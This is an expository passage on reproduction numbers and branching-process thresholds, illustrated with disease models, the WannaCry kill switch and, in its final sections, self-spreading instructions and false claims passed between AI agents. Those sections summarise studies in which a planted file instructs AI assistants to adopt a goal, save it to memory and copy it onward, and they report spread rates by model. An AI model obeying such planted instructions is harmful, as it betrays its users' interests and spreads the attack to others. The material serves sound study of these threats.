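An analyst usually starts with a mechanism: how often members contact hosts, how many contacts succeed, and how long a member stays active. To turn this into a reproduction matrix, the analyst has to decide what counts as a new member, where one generation ends, and which differences between members need separate types. Different ways of counting members and generations change the reproduction number, but not whether it is above or below 1. Leaving out a difference between members that matters can put the number on the wrong side of 1.

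### From rates to a matrix

The usual method is the next-generation matrix, which Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) introduced in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, worked it out for models in which infected people move between a few states at constant rates. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the total time that a member starting in state $i$ can expect to spend in state $j$. Let $\beta_{jk}$ be the rate at which a member in state $j$ produces new members that start in state $k$, while hosts are still plentiful. Then

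$$m_{ik} = \sum_j \tau_{ij}\,\beta_{jk}.$$

Epidemiologists usually put parents in columns and write the matrix as $FV^{-1}$. $F$ holds the rates of new infection, and $V$ holds the rates at which infected people leave each state or move to another. The entries of $V^{-1}$ are the expected times spent in each state.

Van den Driessche and Watmough illustrate the method with a model of tuberculosis. The numbers used here are invented. A newly infected person is "exposed", meaning not yet infectious. Of exposed people, 80% become infectious, and the rest are treated successfully or die. An infectious spell lasts five months on average, during which the person infects 0.3 others per month. A quarter of these spells end in failed treatment, which returns the person to the exposed state.

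After one infectious spell, the chance of another is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An exposed person therefore has 0.8 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 1 infectious spell on average, which makes five months and 1.5 new infections. Someone who is already infectious at the start has 1.25 spells on average and causes 1.875 infections. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 1.875 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\rho(M)$ is 1.5. The second column is zero because every new case starts out exposed, so the second row affects only the initial cases.

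In *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, Van den Driessche (2017) also considers exposed people who are mildly infectious. If each infects 0.03 others per month and an exposed spell lasts four months, they add 1.25 × 4 × 0.03 = 0.15 to the reproduction number, raising it to 1.65.

If exposed people infect nobody, the length of the exposed spell affects how fast cases grow but not the reproduction number. In this example, $\rho$ is 1.5 whether the spell lasts four months or twelve days, but cases eventually double every 17 months with the longer spell and in less than ten months with the shorter one. Diekmann and colleagues show that cases grow in real time exactly when the reproduction number is above 1, so the matrix can show whether cases will grow or decline, but not how fast.

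### What counts as a new member

If we count a failed treatment as a new infection, each exposed person produces 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.25) = 1.4 new members. If we also count the step from exposed to infectious as producing a new member, a full cycle takes two generations and the number per generation is $\sqrt{1.4}$, or about 1.18. When the infection rate falls from 0.3 to 0.16 per month, the number is 0.80 if we count neither, 0.84 if we count failed treatments, and 0.92 if we count both. The three methods always agree on whether the number is above 1. If $x$ is the number of infections per infectious spell, then $0.8x/(1-0.2)$ is above 1 exactly when $0.8x + 0.2$ is.

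Van den Driessche and Watmough accept only the original count, 1.5 in this example, because a relapse doesn't create a newly infected person. Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, describe the line between reproducing and changing state as partly a matter of choice. Either view works for finding the threshold, but the stricter one is safer for planning control. With a reproduction number of 1.5, preventing a third of infections is enough. With the count of 1.4, preventing 29% would seem to be enough, but preventing infections doesn't prevent relapses, so the reproduction number by the original count would still be 1.07.

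*The Failure of R0* shows how arbitrary the count can become with an example that adds the same quantity to the rate of new infections and to the rate of loss. The model doesn't change, but the reproduction number moves closer to 1. Something similar can happen with real data. Suppose a computer worm survives on a machine from one day to the next with probability 0.9 and infects 0.2 other machines per day. An infection lasts ten days on average and causes two more, which gives a reproduction number of 2. An analyst who counts each surviving infection as a new one every day would report 1.1. So we can't compare reproduction numbers from two studies without knowing what counted as a new infection in each.

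### Where one generation ends

In a mosquito-borne disease, people infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people. Suppose one infected person infects 5 mosquitoes on average, and one infected mosquito infects 0.3 people. The matrix has rows (0, 5) and (0.3, 0), and its spectral radius is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.3}$, or about 1.22. If we count only people and treat the mosquito as part of the route between them, the reproduction number is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A positive number and its square root are on the same side of 1, so merging the two steps doesn't change whether survival is possible.

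Diekmann and colleagues mention that the malaria researcher MacDonald counted from person to person, which they describe as looking two generations ahead. (Van den Driessche and Watmough give the same square root for their mosquito model, but their explanation swaps the infectious periods of people and mosquitoes. The product, and so the threshold, is unaffected.)

The two numbers give different percentages because they apply to different control measures. We can reach the threshold by cutting transmission by 18% in both directions, since $1 - 1/1.22 \approx 0.18$, or by 33% in one direction, since $1 - 1/1.5 \approx 0.33$.

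Merging the steps also changes the offspring distribution. If the number of mosquitoes each person infects and the number of people each mosquito infects are both Poisson, the number of people each person infects through mosquitoes has mean 1.5 but varies more than a Poisson variable with that mean. An outbreak started by one infected person survives with probability 0.50, but assuming Poisson offspring with the merged mean would give 0.58.

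### Which differences need a type

A member's type depends on its condition when it comes into existence, which *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* calls its "state-at-infection". The expected times account for later events, such as treatment. This keeps the matrix small, which helps because even ten types require estimates of 100 means.

People with different numbers of contacts usually need separate types. Suppose that 90% of people have one contact, 10% have eleven, and each contact transmits an infection with probability 0.2. The average person has two contacts and would infect 0.4 others, which would make the process subcritical. But infections arrive through contacts, and people with eleven contacts account for 11 of every 20 contacts, so a newly infected person has 0.55 × 11 + 0.45 × 1 = 6.5 contacts on average and infects 1.3 others, which makes the process supercritical.

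When the type of a new case doesn't depend on who caused it, as here, van den Driessche gives the effective number of contacts as the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, which is 2 + 9/2 = 6.5. The matrix for the two types gives the same result, 1.3.

### The type-reproduction number

The spectral radius determines how much to cut if every entry is reduced by the same percentage. But control often reaches only one type, as when a health agency sprays mosquitoes. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, introduced a threshold quantity for this situation, the type-reproduction number. It is the mean number of new type-$i$ members that one type-$i$ member causes, directly or through chains of other types.

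For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, a type 1 member has $a$ offspring of its own type and $b$ of type 2. Each of these starts a chain of $1/(1-d)$ type 2 members on average, including itself, and each member of the chain has $c$ offspring of type 1. The type-reproduction number of type 1 is therefore

$$t_1 = a + \frac{bc}{1-d}, \qquad \text{provided } d < 1.$$

Diekmann and colleagues had already used this way of counting for groups that mix mainly among themselves. They treated each whole chain of infections within a group as one "clan" and calculated how many new clans it starts.

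For Matsuoka's matrix, with rows (0.75, 0.40) and (0.55, 0.45), this gives the 1.15 already found for N agents and 0.45 + 0.22/0.25 = 1.33 for S agents. To reach the threshold by acting on one type, we have to prevent a share $1 - 1/t$ of everything its members cause, where $t$ is the value for that type. Preventing the same share of new members of that type also works, because every loop back to the type includes one step that produces a new member of it.

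Van den Driessche also describes a more general version, the target reproduction number, which allows control to act on any chosen set of entries. For Matsuoka's matrix, the options are:

| What control reduces | Reproduction number | Cut needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 1.09 | 8% |
| Everything N agents cause | 1.15 | 13% |
| Everything S agents cause | 1.33 | 25% |
| Spread from N to N only | 1.25 | 20% |
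| Spread from N to S only | 1.60 | 37.5% |
| Spread from S to N only | 1.60 | 37.5% |
| Spread from S to S only | 3.75 | 73% |

In the long-run mix of types, 100 compromised agents compromise about 109 others, and each of the top three options prevents between 9 and 10 of these. The percentages differ mainly because N agents do more of the spreading. A smaller percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean less work, and the best option depends on how much work it takes to protect each class.

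### When acting on one type fails

If $d$ is above 1, type 2 can sustain itself, and no amount of control on type 1 can bring the process below the threshold. *Structure of epidemic models* points this out for the two-type formula. The formula still produces a number in this case, but the number is misleading. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.2), it gives 0.5 + 0.09/(−0.2) = 0.05, which looks safe, but $\rho$ is 1.31, and type 2 would still have a reproduction number of 1.2 if type 1 disappeared entirely.

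With more than two types, the uncontrolled types have to be checked together, by deleting the controlled type's row and column from the matrix and calculating the spectral radius of what remains. If it is above 1, the remaining types form what Roberts and Heesterbeek call a reservoir of infection, and control has to reach at least one of them. This can happen even when each remaining type is subcritical on its own. For example, two untreated types that each average 0.6 offspring of each of the two types, as in the counterexample to Maitra's loop test, have a spectral radius of 1.2 together.

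Bringing $\rho$ below 1 may also fail to end a process that is already large, because the matrix doesn't account for members helping each other reproduce. Van den Driessche and Watmough discuss a tuberculosis model in which repeated exposure makes infected people become infectious sooner. This doesn't change the reproduction number, because repeated exposure is negligible when cases are rare. But if the effect is strong enough, a large introduction can grow even when the reproduction number is slightly below 1, although a small one dies out.

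### Networks of AI agents

In a network, every node can be its own type. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use this approach for false claims that pass between AI agents. An agent that receives a claim either rejects it, or adopts it and repeats it until a correction arrives. Each entry of their matrix is again a rate multiplied by an expected time. The rate is how often the sender exposes the receiver, multiplied by the probability that the receiver is open to the claim and adopts it. The time is how long the sender is expected to keep repeating the claim. Their matrix has senders in columns, unlike the ones above.

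Suppose that every exposure leads to adoption with the same probability $\alpha$, and each link carries an expected exposure $w$ while the sender is repeating the claim. If every agent has $k$ links, each row sums to $\alpha w k$, and so

$$\rho = \alpha w k.$$

More links per agent therefore mean a higher $\rho$. If instead each sender divides a fixed total exposure $B$ among its recipients, each row sums to $\alpha B$ however many recipients there are. Since $\rho$ lies between the smallest and largest row sums, it equals $\alpha B$ whenever every agent has at least one recipient. Adding links then weakens the individual links but doesn't change the threshold.

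Which rule applies depends on how the system sends messages. An agent that broadcasts everything to all its neighbours has a fixed exposure per link, while one that may send only ten messages a day is closer to having a fixed budget. A claim that denser networks are riskier is incomplete unless it specifies how agents send messages.

Links also let agents compare answers, a benefit that Niu and colleagues model as a majority vote among independent agents. With 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. At a fixed exposure of 0.12 per link, a network in which all agents have the same number of links stays subcritical with up to 24 links per agent if $\alpha$ is 1/3, but only up to 12 if $\alpha$ is 2/3. In the second case, no network can stay subcritical and give its agents 90% accuracy. Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit,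 since instances of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs can be correlated.

They also ran 21,000 simulations of 32 agents, with 500 for each combination of seven network densities, three values of $\alpha$ and two exposure rules. They counted a simulation as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. The table gives four of their results with fixed exposure per link. For comparison, the last column gives the probability that a one-type branching process with the same reproduction number reaches seven members from one founder. Its offspring distribution is geometric because how long an agent repeats the claim is exponentially distributed.

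| Links per agent | $\alpha$ | $\rho$ | Simulated outbreaks | Branching process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 4.6% | 9% |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 30% |
| 16 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 26.6% | 33% |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2.40 | 58.4% | 59% |

Outbreaks become more common as $\rho$ rises, with no abrupt change at $\rho = 1$. Most of the simulated figures are well below those for the branching process, probably because agents that have just rejected the claim or received a correction can't adopt the claim for a while, so hosts run out. With a fixed budget and $\alpha$ at 2/3, $\rho$ was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak varied between 15.8% and 28.2%.

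When each node is its own type, the shortage of hosts is severe because each type has only one host. In a ring where each agent passes the claim to each neighbour with probability 0.6, $\rho$ is 1.2. But half of that comes from passing the claim back to the agent it came from. If agents can't adopt the claim twice, each new adopter has only one neighbour left to persuade and persuades 0.6 agents on average, so the claim dies out however long the ring is.

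### The experiment with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested a real language model, xAI's grok-4.3. They connected six instances in a ring, in a denser network with four links per agent, and in a complete network where each agent had five. They made up 36 tasks with two possible answers and planted a false answer in one agent for each task. On average, 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours adopted the answer directly from that agent in the three networks. One third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in each network, so the increase came entirely from exposing more of them.

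The design largely fixed these numbers in advance. Each agent had a correct private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while a neighbour's false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher number or, when the two were equal, answered that it was unsure. Two of the six private sources had a stated reliability below 0.80, and Niu and colleagues rotated the six evenly around the network, so the adoption rate was one-third. They describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following and say it doesn't estimate how readily agents pick up false claims by themselves.

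Twelve of the tasks were run until the claim stopped spreading. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks. In the complete network it always stopped after one generation, even though it had persuaded 1.667 agents on average. The spectral radius $\rho$ there is exactly 1, not 1.667, because in any one task only the two agents with the weakest private sources could adopt the claim, and each could pass it only to the other. Even that value assumes the two agents can keep persuading each other, which was impossible because each agent was asked only once.

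## Shared shocks, limited hosts and repeated introduction

The false claim in the grok-4.3 experiment stopped spreading because it ran out of agents that could still adopt it, which violated the assumption that hosts never run out. The other two assumptions, that members reproduce independently and that the offspring distribution never changes, often fail together because one event, such as a holiday or a software update, can change conditions for every member at once.

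### Which average matters

Suppose each generation is good or bad with equal probability, regardless of earlier generations. Every member averages 2 offspring in a good generation and 0.4 in a bad one. These average to 1.2, so the mean population over all possible histories grows by 20% per generation, yet extinction is certain.

In a single history with known conditions, the mean size of generation $n$ is the product $m_0 m_1 \cdots m_{n-1}$. A good and a bad generation together multiply this mean by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A long history contains about equal numbers of each, so the mean is multiplied by about $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ per generation on average and shrinks to zero. The chance that anyone is left can't exceed the mean size, so it goes to zero too.

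After 100 generations, the mean over all histories is about 83 million, but the mean for a history with 50 good and 50 bad generations is 0.000014. Most of the 83 million comes from histories with about 83 good generations, and fewer than one history in a hundred billion has that many.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the quantity that matters is the mean of $\log m$. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved the general result. They assume that the conditions in each generation are independent draws from one distribution, and that the mean of $|\log m|$ is finite. Then

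- if $E[\log m] \le 0$, extinction is certain;
- if $E[\log m] > 0$, survival is possible, provided that the mean of $|\log(1-p_0)|$ is also finite.

Here $1 - p_0$ is the chance that a member has any offspring under the conditions of its generation. The proviso excludes conditions that too often come too close to preventing everyone from reproducing. According to *Branching within branching I* (2015), extinction is certain whenever the proviso fails, even if the mean of $\log m$ is positive. As before, a process in which everyone always has exactly one offspring is an exception. Athreya and Karlin extended the theory in 1971 to conditions that may depend on those of earlier generations.

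The ecologists Lewontin and Cohen had found an equivalent threshold for populations in a variable environment, as Keiding (1974) points out in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*. The branching model also shows that a population below the threshold reaches zero in finite time, and that one above it may too.

Certain extinction can still take a long time. The chance of surviving a given history is at most 1 and at most the product of the means, so it is also at most that product raised to any power $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Averaging over histories gives

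$$P(Z_n > 0) \le \big(E[m^\theta]\big)^n.$$

In the example, the best choice is $\theta \approx 0.17$, which gives a bound of $0.990^n$, still 38% at generation 100. The true probability is lower, but apart from a factor of order $n^{-3/2}$, it also declines by about 1% per generation in the long run, even though a typical history loses 11% per generation. Most lines that last have had unusually good conditions. *On the survival of a class of subcritical branching processes* (2013) divides subcritical processes into finer classes, and this one is "weakly subcritical".

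The order of good and bad generations matters as well. If offspring numbers are geometric and $P_k$ is the product of the first $k$ means, the chance of reaching generation $n$ is exactly

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/P_1 + 1/P_2 + \dots + 1/P_n}.$$

Suppose a line starts with one individual and the number of offspring per individual follows a geometric distribution. If the mean is 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 in successive generations, the line has a 31% chance of surviving to the fourth generation. If the order is reversed, the chance falls to 10%, because bad conditions are most likely to end a line when it is small. The mean size of the fourth generation is 1 in both cases.

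Extra founders also help less than they would if their lines were independent. Suppose, to invent an example, that a line has a 90% chance of dying out in half of all histories, and a 10% chance in the other half. One founder's line then dies out with probability 0.5, and independent lines from ten founders would all die out with probability 0.001. But if the ten founders share the same history, that probability is $(0.9^{10} + 0.1^{10})/2$, or about 0.17. Smith and Wilkinson prove that the extinction probability for $k$ founders always has this form, as the average of the $k$th power of one random quantity that doesn't depend on $k$.

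### WannaCry and its kill switch

A shock that disables every member has $m = 0$, so $\log m$ is minus infinity and Smith and Wilkinson's conditions don't hold. But if each generation has a chance $c$ of such a shock, the process lasts $n$ generations with probability at most $(1-c)^n$, however fast it grows before a shock.

The WannaCry worm came close to this. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, encrypting files and demanding a ransom, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Mackenzie explains in *WannaCry Aftershock* that each new copy first checked whether a certain web domain was live, and spread and encrypted files only if it wasn't. Nobody owned the domain until two British researchers registered it that day. One of them called this an accident in the title of his account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global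 Cyber Attacks* (2017).

From then on, a new copy that could reach the domain had no offspring, wherever it was. A population of 200,000 would have been safe from sudden extinction if the copies had stopped independently, but a large population gives no protection against a shared shock. The theory has milder versions of this. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) shows that, when the distribution of $\log m$ has heavy tails, a critical process that dies out late typically has an exponentially large population one generation before extinction, and a single very bad generation then ends it.

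Microsoft had released the software patch in March, but somebody had to install it on each machine. According to the National Audit Office, 44% of English GP practices had applied the necessary patches by the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began. A patch also protects only the machine that receives it, and Mackenzie notes that a computer infected before patching would still try to infect others. Patching therefore gradually reduced the number of available hosts, while the domain acted on new copies everywhere within hours.

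Even so, the kill switch did not end WannaCry, because it didn't work on every type. By 14 May, researchers had a sample without the check. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a variant that checked a different domain, which the company had just registered. In the last three months of 2018, the security company Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts by WannaCry to infect its customers' machines. The original file accounted for 40 of them. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the 12,481 different files involved. Those 2,725 files accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the check. They also had a damaged archive, so they spread without encrypting anything. These figures are counts of attempts rather than infected machines, so we can't tell from them how large the population was.

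Registering the domain set the original type's row in the reproduction matrix to roughly zero and left the altered types' rows unchanged. A shared shock makes extinction certain only if no surviving type can sustain itself.

A shock that leaves a small share of members alive may have to recur often to make extinction certain. Suppose $m = 1.5$ and each shock leaves only a share $\varepsilon$ of the affected generation's offspring. If a shock comes with probability $c$ per generation, the mean of $\log m$ is $\log 1.5 + c\log\varepsilon$. Shocks that remove 99% of offspring make extinction certain if they come at least once every 11 generations on average. For shocks that remove 99.99%, once every 22 generations is enough. Using the average of $m$ instead would suggest that 99% shocks have to come every three generations, which greatly understates the effect of rare, severe shocks.

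### When the types take turns

With several types, the spectral radius under each set of conditions isn't enough to settle whether the process can last. Take the two matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so extinction is certain under either set of conditions alone. Under $A$, type 1 members have many type 2 offspring, but type 2 members have few offspring of any kind. Under $B$, the roles are reversed.

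Now let the conditions alternate. In an $A$ generation, 100 members of type 1 have on average 50 offspring of type 1 and 200 of type 2. The next generation is a $B$ generation, which favours type 2, so these produce 425 members of type 1 and 100 of type 2. The matrix for two generations is

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a spectral radius of 4.49. The population therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{4.49} \approx 2.12$ per generation in the long run. Since every two-generation step uses the same matrix, the ordinary extinction theorem applies to the steps, and survival is possible from either type. An analyst who studied each set of conditions separately would have concluded twice that the process must die out.

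Alternating between two environments can also make a population die out even though it could grow in either one alone. For example, type 1 might average 2 offspring of its own type in even generations and 0.1 in odd ones, while type 2 does the reverse and neither type produces the other. The mean offspring matrix then has a spectral radius of 2 in every generation. But the expected number of each type is multiplied by $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ every two generations, or by $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ per generation on average.

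When conditions follow no fixed cycle, the Lyapunov exponent takes the place of $\log \rho$. It is the long-run average growth rate of the product of the matrices,

$$\pi = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac1n\, E\big[\log \lVert M_0 M_1 \cdots M_{n-1} \rVert\big],$$

where $\lVert M \rVert$ can be the largest row sum. If the matrix never changes, $\pi$ equals $\log \rho(M)$. With one type it equals the mean of $\log m$. Morand gives the theorem, which he attributes to Athreya and Karlin and to Kaplan: extinction is certain if $\pi$ is negative, and survival is possible from every type if $\pi$ is positive. The conditions may depend on earlier ones, provided that their statistical pattern doesn't change over time and a single long history is representative of it. The theorem also requires every entry of every matrix to stay between two fixed positive bounds, and puts a bound on how unevenly members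 reproduce.

If a coin toss determines whether $A$ or $B$ applies in each generation, $\pi$ is about 0.27, so the population grows by a factor of about 1.31 per generation. This is slower than under strict alternation, because several $A$ generations in a row waste the type 2 members. It is also slower than the mean over all histories, which grows by a factor of 1.5, the spectral radius of the average of the two matrices. The zeros in $A$ and $B$ violate the theorem's condition on the entries, but replacing them with 0.01 fixes this. The replacement can only raise $\pi$, and each matrix alone remains subcritical, with a spectral radius of 0.64.

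No general formula gives $\pi$ in terms of the separate spectral radii, because $\pi$ depends on the order in which conditions occur. In practice, estimating $\pi$ requires either simulating a long product of matrices or using records that cover many changes of conditions.

### When hosts run out

In a finite population, the branching model is accurate until attempts start to land on hosts that have already been reached. Suppose each attempt goes to one of $N$ hosts at random, and no host can be reached twice. By the time the process has reached $T$ hosts, about $T^2/2N$ attempts have been wasted on average, which is a small number until $T$ approaches $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 hosts, there is about a 40% chance of at least one wasted attempt by the time 100 have been reached. When 1,000 have been reached, the effective reproduction number is still only 10% below its starting value.

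The early phase, while hosts are still plentiful, usually lasts long enough to settle whether the process takes off. With Poisson offspring and $m = 1.5$, a population of 100 members has practically no chance of dying out before hosts become scarce, so the extinction probability of 0.42 remains a good estimate of how often a single introduction fails. But the approximation doesn't hold for many generations. A population growing at that rate passes 100 members after about 11 generations and 1,000 after about 17. Making the host population a hundred times larger adds only about 11 generations to the early phase.

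How far a large outbreak goes follows from the final-size equation. Let $z$ be the share of hosts that the process eventually reaches. Each of the $zN$ members makes $m$ attempts on average, so a given host is the target of $mz$ attempts on average. If these are random, it escapes them all with probability $e^{-mz}$, and therefore

$$1 - z = e^{-mz}.$$

For $m = 1.5$, the positive solution is 0.58. The number of members per generation starts to fall once the process has reached a third of the hosts, because the effective reproduction number is then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The members alive at that point still go on to reach new hosts.

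The figure of 0.58 is also the probability that a Poisson process with $m = 1.5$ survives, because replacing $z$ by $1 - q$ turns the final-size equation into $q = f(q)$. The two quantities differ when reproduction is uneven, so we can't estimate the size of an outbreak from the chance that it happens. With $k = 0.1$, a single introduction takes off only 7% of the time, but an outbreak that does take off still reaches about 58% of a large population. By then there are so many members that their differences average out, provided that hosts are equally easy to reach.

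With several types, write $N_i$ for the number of type-$i$ hosts and $z_i$ for the share of them reached. The equation becomes

$$1 - z_j = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{N_i\, m_{ij}\, z_i}{N_j}\Big).$$

For Matsuoka's first matrix, with equal numbers of N and S agents, a large outbreak reaches 19% of N agents and 12% of S agents. The calculation assumes that a cleaned agent is immune, which may well be wrong, because an agent that still reads the same messages can pick up the same instructions again.

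### Reinfection and very long persistence

If hosts can be infected again, the process needn't die out. In the simplest model, an infected host tries to infect others at a constant rate, recovers at a constant rate, and can be infected again immediately. When a share $y$ of hosts is infected, the effective reproduction number is $m(1-y)$. It equals 1 at $y = 1 - 1/m$, so for $m = 1.5$ the infected share settles around a third.

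It must still end, because with finitely many hosts there is always at least some fixed chance that all the infected ones recover before any further attempt succeeds. For large $N$, the mean time to extinction from the settled level is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\;\frac{m}{(m-1)^2}\;e^{N(\log m - 1 + 1/m)},$$

measured in average lengths of one infection. With $m = 1.5$, this gives roughly 2,000 for 100 hosts, 2 million for 200 and $10^{31}$ for 1,000. The ordinary theorem answers "certain extinction" in all three cases, which is of no practical use in the last.

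During this long phase, the number of infected hosts follows a quasi-stationary distribution, which stays the same over time as long as the process hasn't ended. *General criteria for the study of quasi-stationarity* (Champagnat and Villemonais, 2018) notes that the remaining lifetime of a process started from such a distribution is exponential. The chance of ending in the next month is therefore the same after one year as after ten, so a long, stable record doesn't indicate that the process is about to end.

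The enormous lifetimes depend on hosts recovering independently. If an event that clears every host has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each infection length, the process lasts at most 1,000 infection lengths on average, whether there are 1,000 hosts or a billion. In large populations, a shared shock is usually the most likely cause of extinction, so estimating how often such shocks occur is more useful than refining the estimate of $m$.

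### A steady supply of new chains

A subcritical process can also persist if new members keep arriving from outside. Suppose that $\lambda$ arrive per generation on average. Then

$$E[Z_{n+1}] = m\,E[Z_n] + \lambda,$$

and the mean settles at $\lambda/(1-m)$, with the gap shrinking by a factor of $m$ each generation. With $m = 0.9$ and two arrivals per generation, the mean is 20. Every chain dies out, but new ones replace them. Halving the arrivals halves the mean, and so does lowering $m$ from 0.9 to 0.8. At $m = 1$ there is no settled level, and the mean rises by $\lambda$ per generation for ever.

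Staying level for years is therefore no evidence that a population sustains itself. To tell whether it does, we need to know where its members came from. At the settled level, the share of members that came from outside is $1 - m$, so if records trace 10% of them to an outside source, $m$ is about 0.9 and cutting off the source will end the process. Counting local cases with unknown parents as arrivals makes the estimate of $m$ too low.

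With several types, the mean numbers settle at $\lambda(I - M)^{-1}$ if $\rho(M)$ is below 1, where $\lambda$ is now a row vector of arrivals by type. In Matsuoka's better-protected system, if one compromised N agent arrives per generation, the averages settle at 1.56 compromised N agents and 0.14 compromised S agents.

When arrivals are rare, the process can be empty for long periods despite these means. If arrivals are Poisson, the fraction of time it is empty is $e^{-\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the average number of generations in which a single line has any members. At $m = 0.9$, $L$ is about 4.0 for Poisson offspring and 1.6 for offspring with $k = 0.1$. With one arrival every five generations, the mean population is 2 in both cases, but the first process is empty 45% of the time and the second 72%. It is therefore often wrong to conclude from an empty generation that the process has ended.

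### Dormant carriers

New chains can also come from the process itself. A dormant carrier, such as an infected computer that is switched off, doesn't reproduce but can become active again. The process is extinct only when no active or dormant carriers are left, so dormant carriers need their own type in the matrix.

Suppose that an active member has $m$ active offspring on average and leaves $d$ dormant carriers. In each generation, a dormant carrier wakes with probability $w$, stays dormant with probability $s$, and is otherwise destroyed. The matrix has rows $(m, d)$ and $(w, s)$, and the type-reproduction number of active members is

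$$m + d\,\frac{w}{1-s}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a dormant carrier ever wakes. If $m = 0.9$, $d = 0.5$ and this chance is 30%, the total is $0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.05$, so the process can last even though the active members alone would die out.

The average length of dormancy doesn't affect this threshold as long as a carrier's chance of eventually waking stays the same, but longer dormancy slows growth. The mean population grows by 2.2% per generation if dormancy lasts 10 generations on average, and by 0.4% if it lasts 100. Long dormancy also makes extinction harder to confirm. With an average of 100 generations, a carrier left behind by the last active member has a 37% chance of still being dormant after 100 generations without activity, and an 11% chance of waking after that.

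Machines still infected with the original WannaCry are something like dormant carriers, because the worm stops only while it can reach the domain. *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*, in PC Gamer, reports that Jamie Hankins, one of the two researchers who registered the domain, counted 220,648 internet addresses that contacted it in 24 hours. He cautioned that such counts are unlikely to be fully accurate. They may also include people studying the worm. The National Audit Office reported 92 more health organisations whose systems had contacted the domain, but noted that some might have done so as part of their security work.

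If the domain went offline, these copies could all become active again at about the same time rather than independently, so the restart would begin with too many founders to die out by chance. Mackenzie concludes that keeping the domain online is the only thing preventing a second outbreak. The copies would probably do damage where they are, since an original copy that can't reach the domain encrypts files. It is less clear whether they would spread far, because that depends on how many unpatched machines remain within reach. Mackenzie also found that the original version skips any machine that already carries one of the damaged variants, which leaves it fewer hosts.

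## Instructions and tools that spread between AI agents

WannaCry copied itself, so most of its copies were exact, whereas instructions that spread between AI agents depend on a language model to copy them. An agent has to read the text, keep it, and write it out again where another agent will find it. The model may refuse, reword the text, or leave part of it out. Four papers from 2026 measured or modelled this spread, all in simulations or on closed test systems. Each reports numbers that resemble reproduction numbers, but some of these measure something else.

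### What reproduces

The reproducing unit is a piece of text or code. It can exist in an agent's memory (usually a file of notes that the agent reads at the start of each session), in a document, or in a tool (a small program that agents store and reuse). Each location needs its own type in the reproduction matrix.

One full generation runs from one agent to the next. An agent reads a document that contains the instructions and saves them to its memory. Later, while doing another task, it writes them into a new document. A second agent reads that document and saves the instructions to its own memory. If any step fails, the instructions stop spreading by that route.

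As with people and mosquitoes, we can count only the agents and treat documents as part of the route between them, but this hides the fact that a document remains after an agent reads it and can keep infecting readers for a long time. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove the documents it has already written.

### Documents passed between assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The study simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, half of them in workplaces and half in private life. Each person had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't message each other, and only read or wrote files when their users asked them to. One file in each group contained instructions to adopt a goal, such as recording that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and to pass it on. The study ran every group twice with each of four language models.

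The researchers measured the depth of a chain in hops. An assistant that picks up the goal from the original file is at hop 1, one that picks it up from a file the first assistant wrote is at hop 2, and so on. The share of runs that reached hop 4 was 24% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% with Kimi-K2.6, 61% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many runs ended while a chain was still going, so the researchers corrected for this when they estimated the chance that a chain that has reached one hop will reach the next. The estimates were 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

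These continuation probabilities describe the deepest chain in a run, not the offspring of one assistant, so they aren't reproduction numbers. In an unlimited population, a constant continuation probability below 1 would mean certain extinction, whereas in a supercritical process the probability approaches 1 as the surviving population grows. But the groups had only 7.6 people on average, so a chain that reached hop 4 had used up about half of a typical group. Data from such small groups therefore can't show whether the process was subcritical, or supercritical but ran out of assistants.

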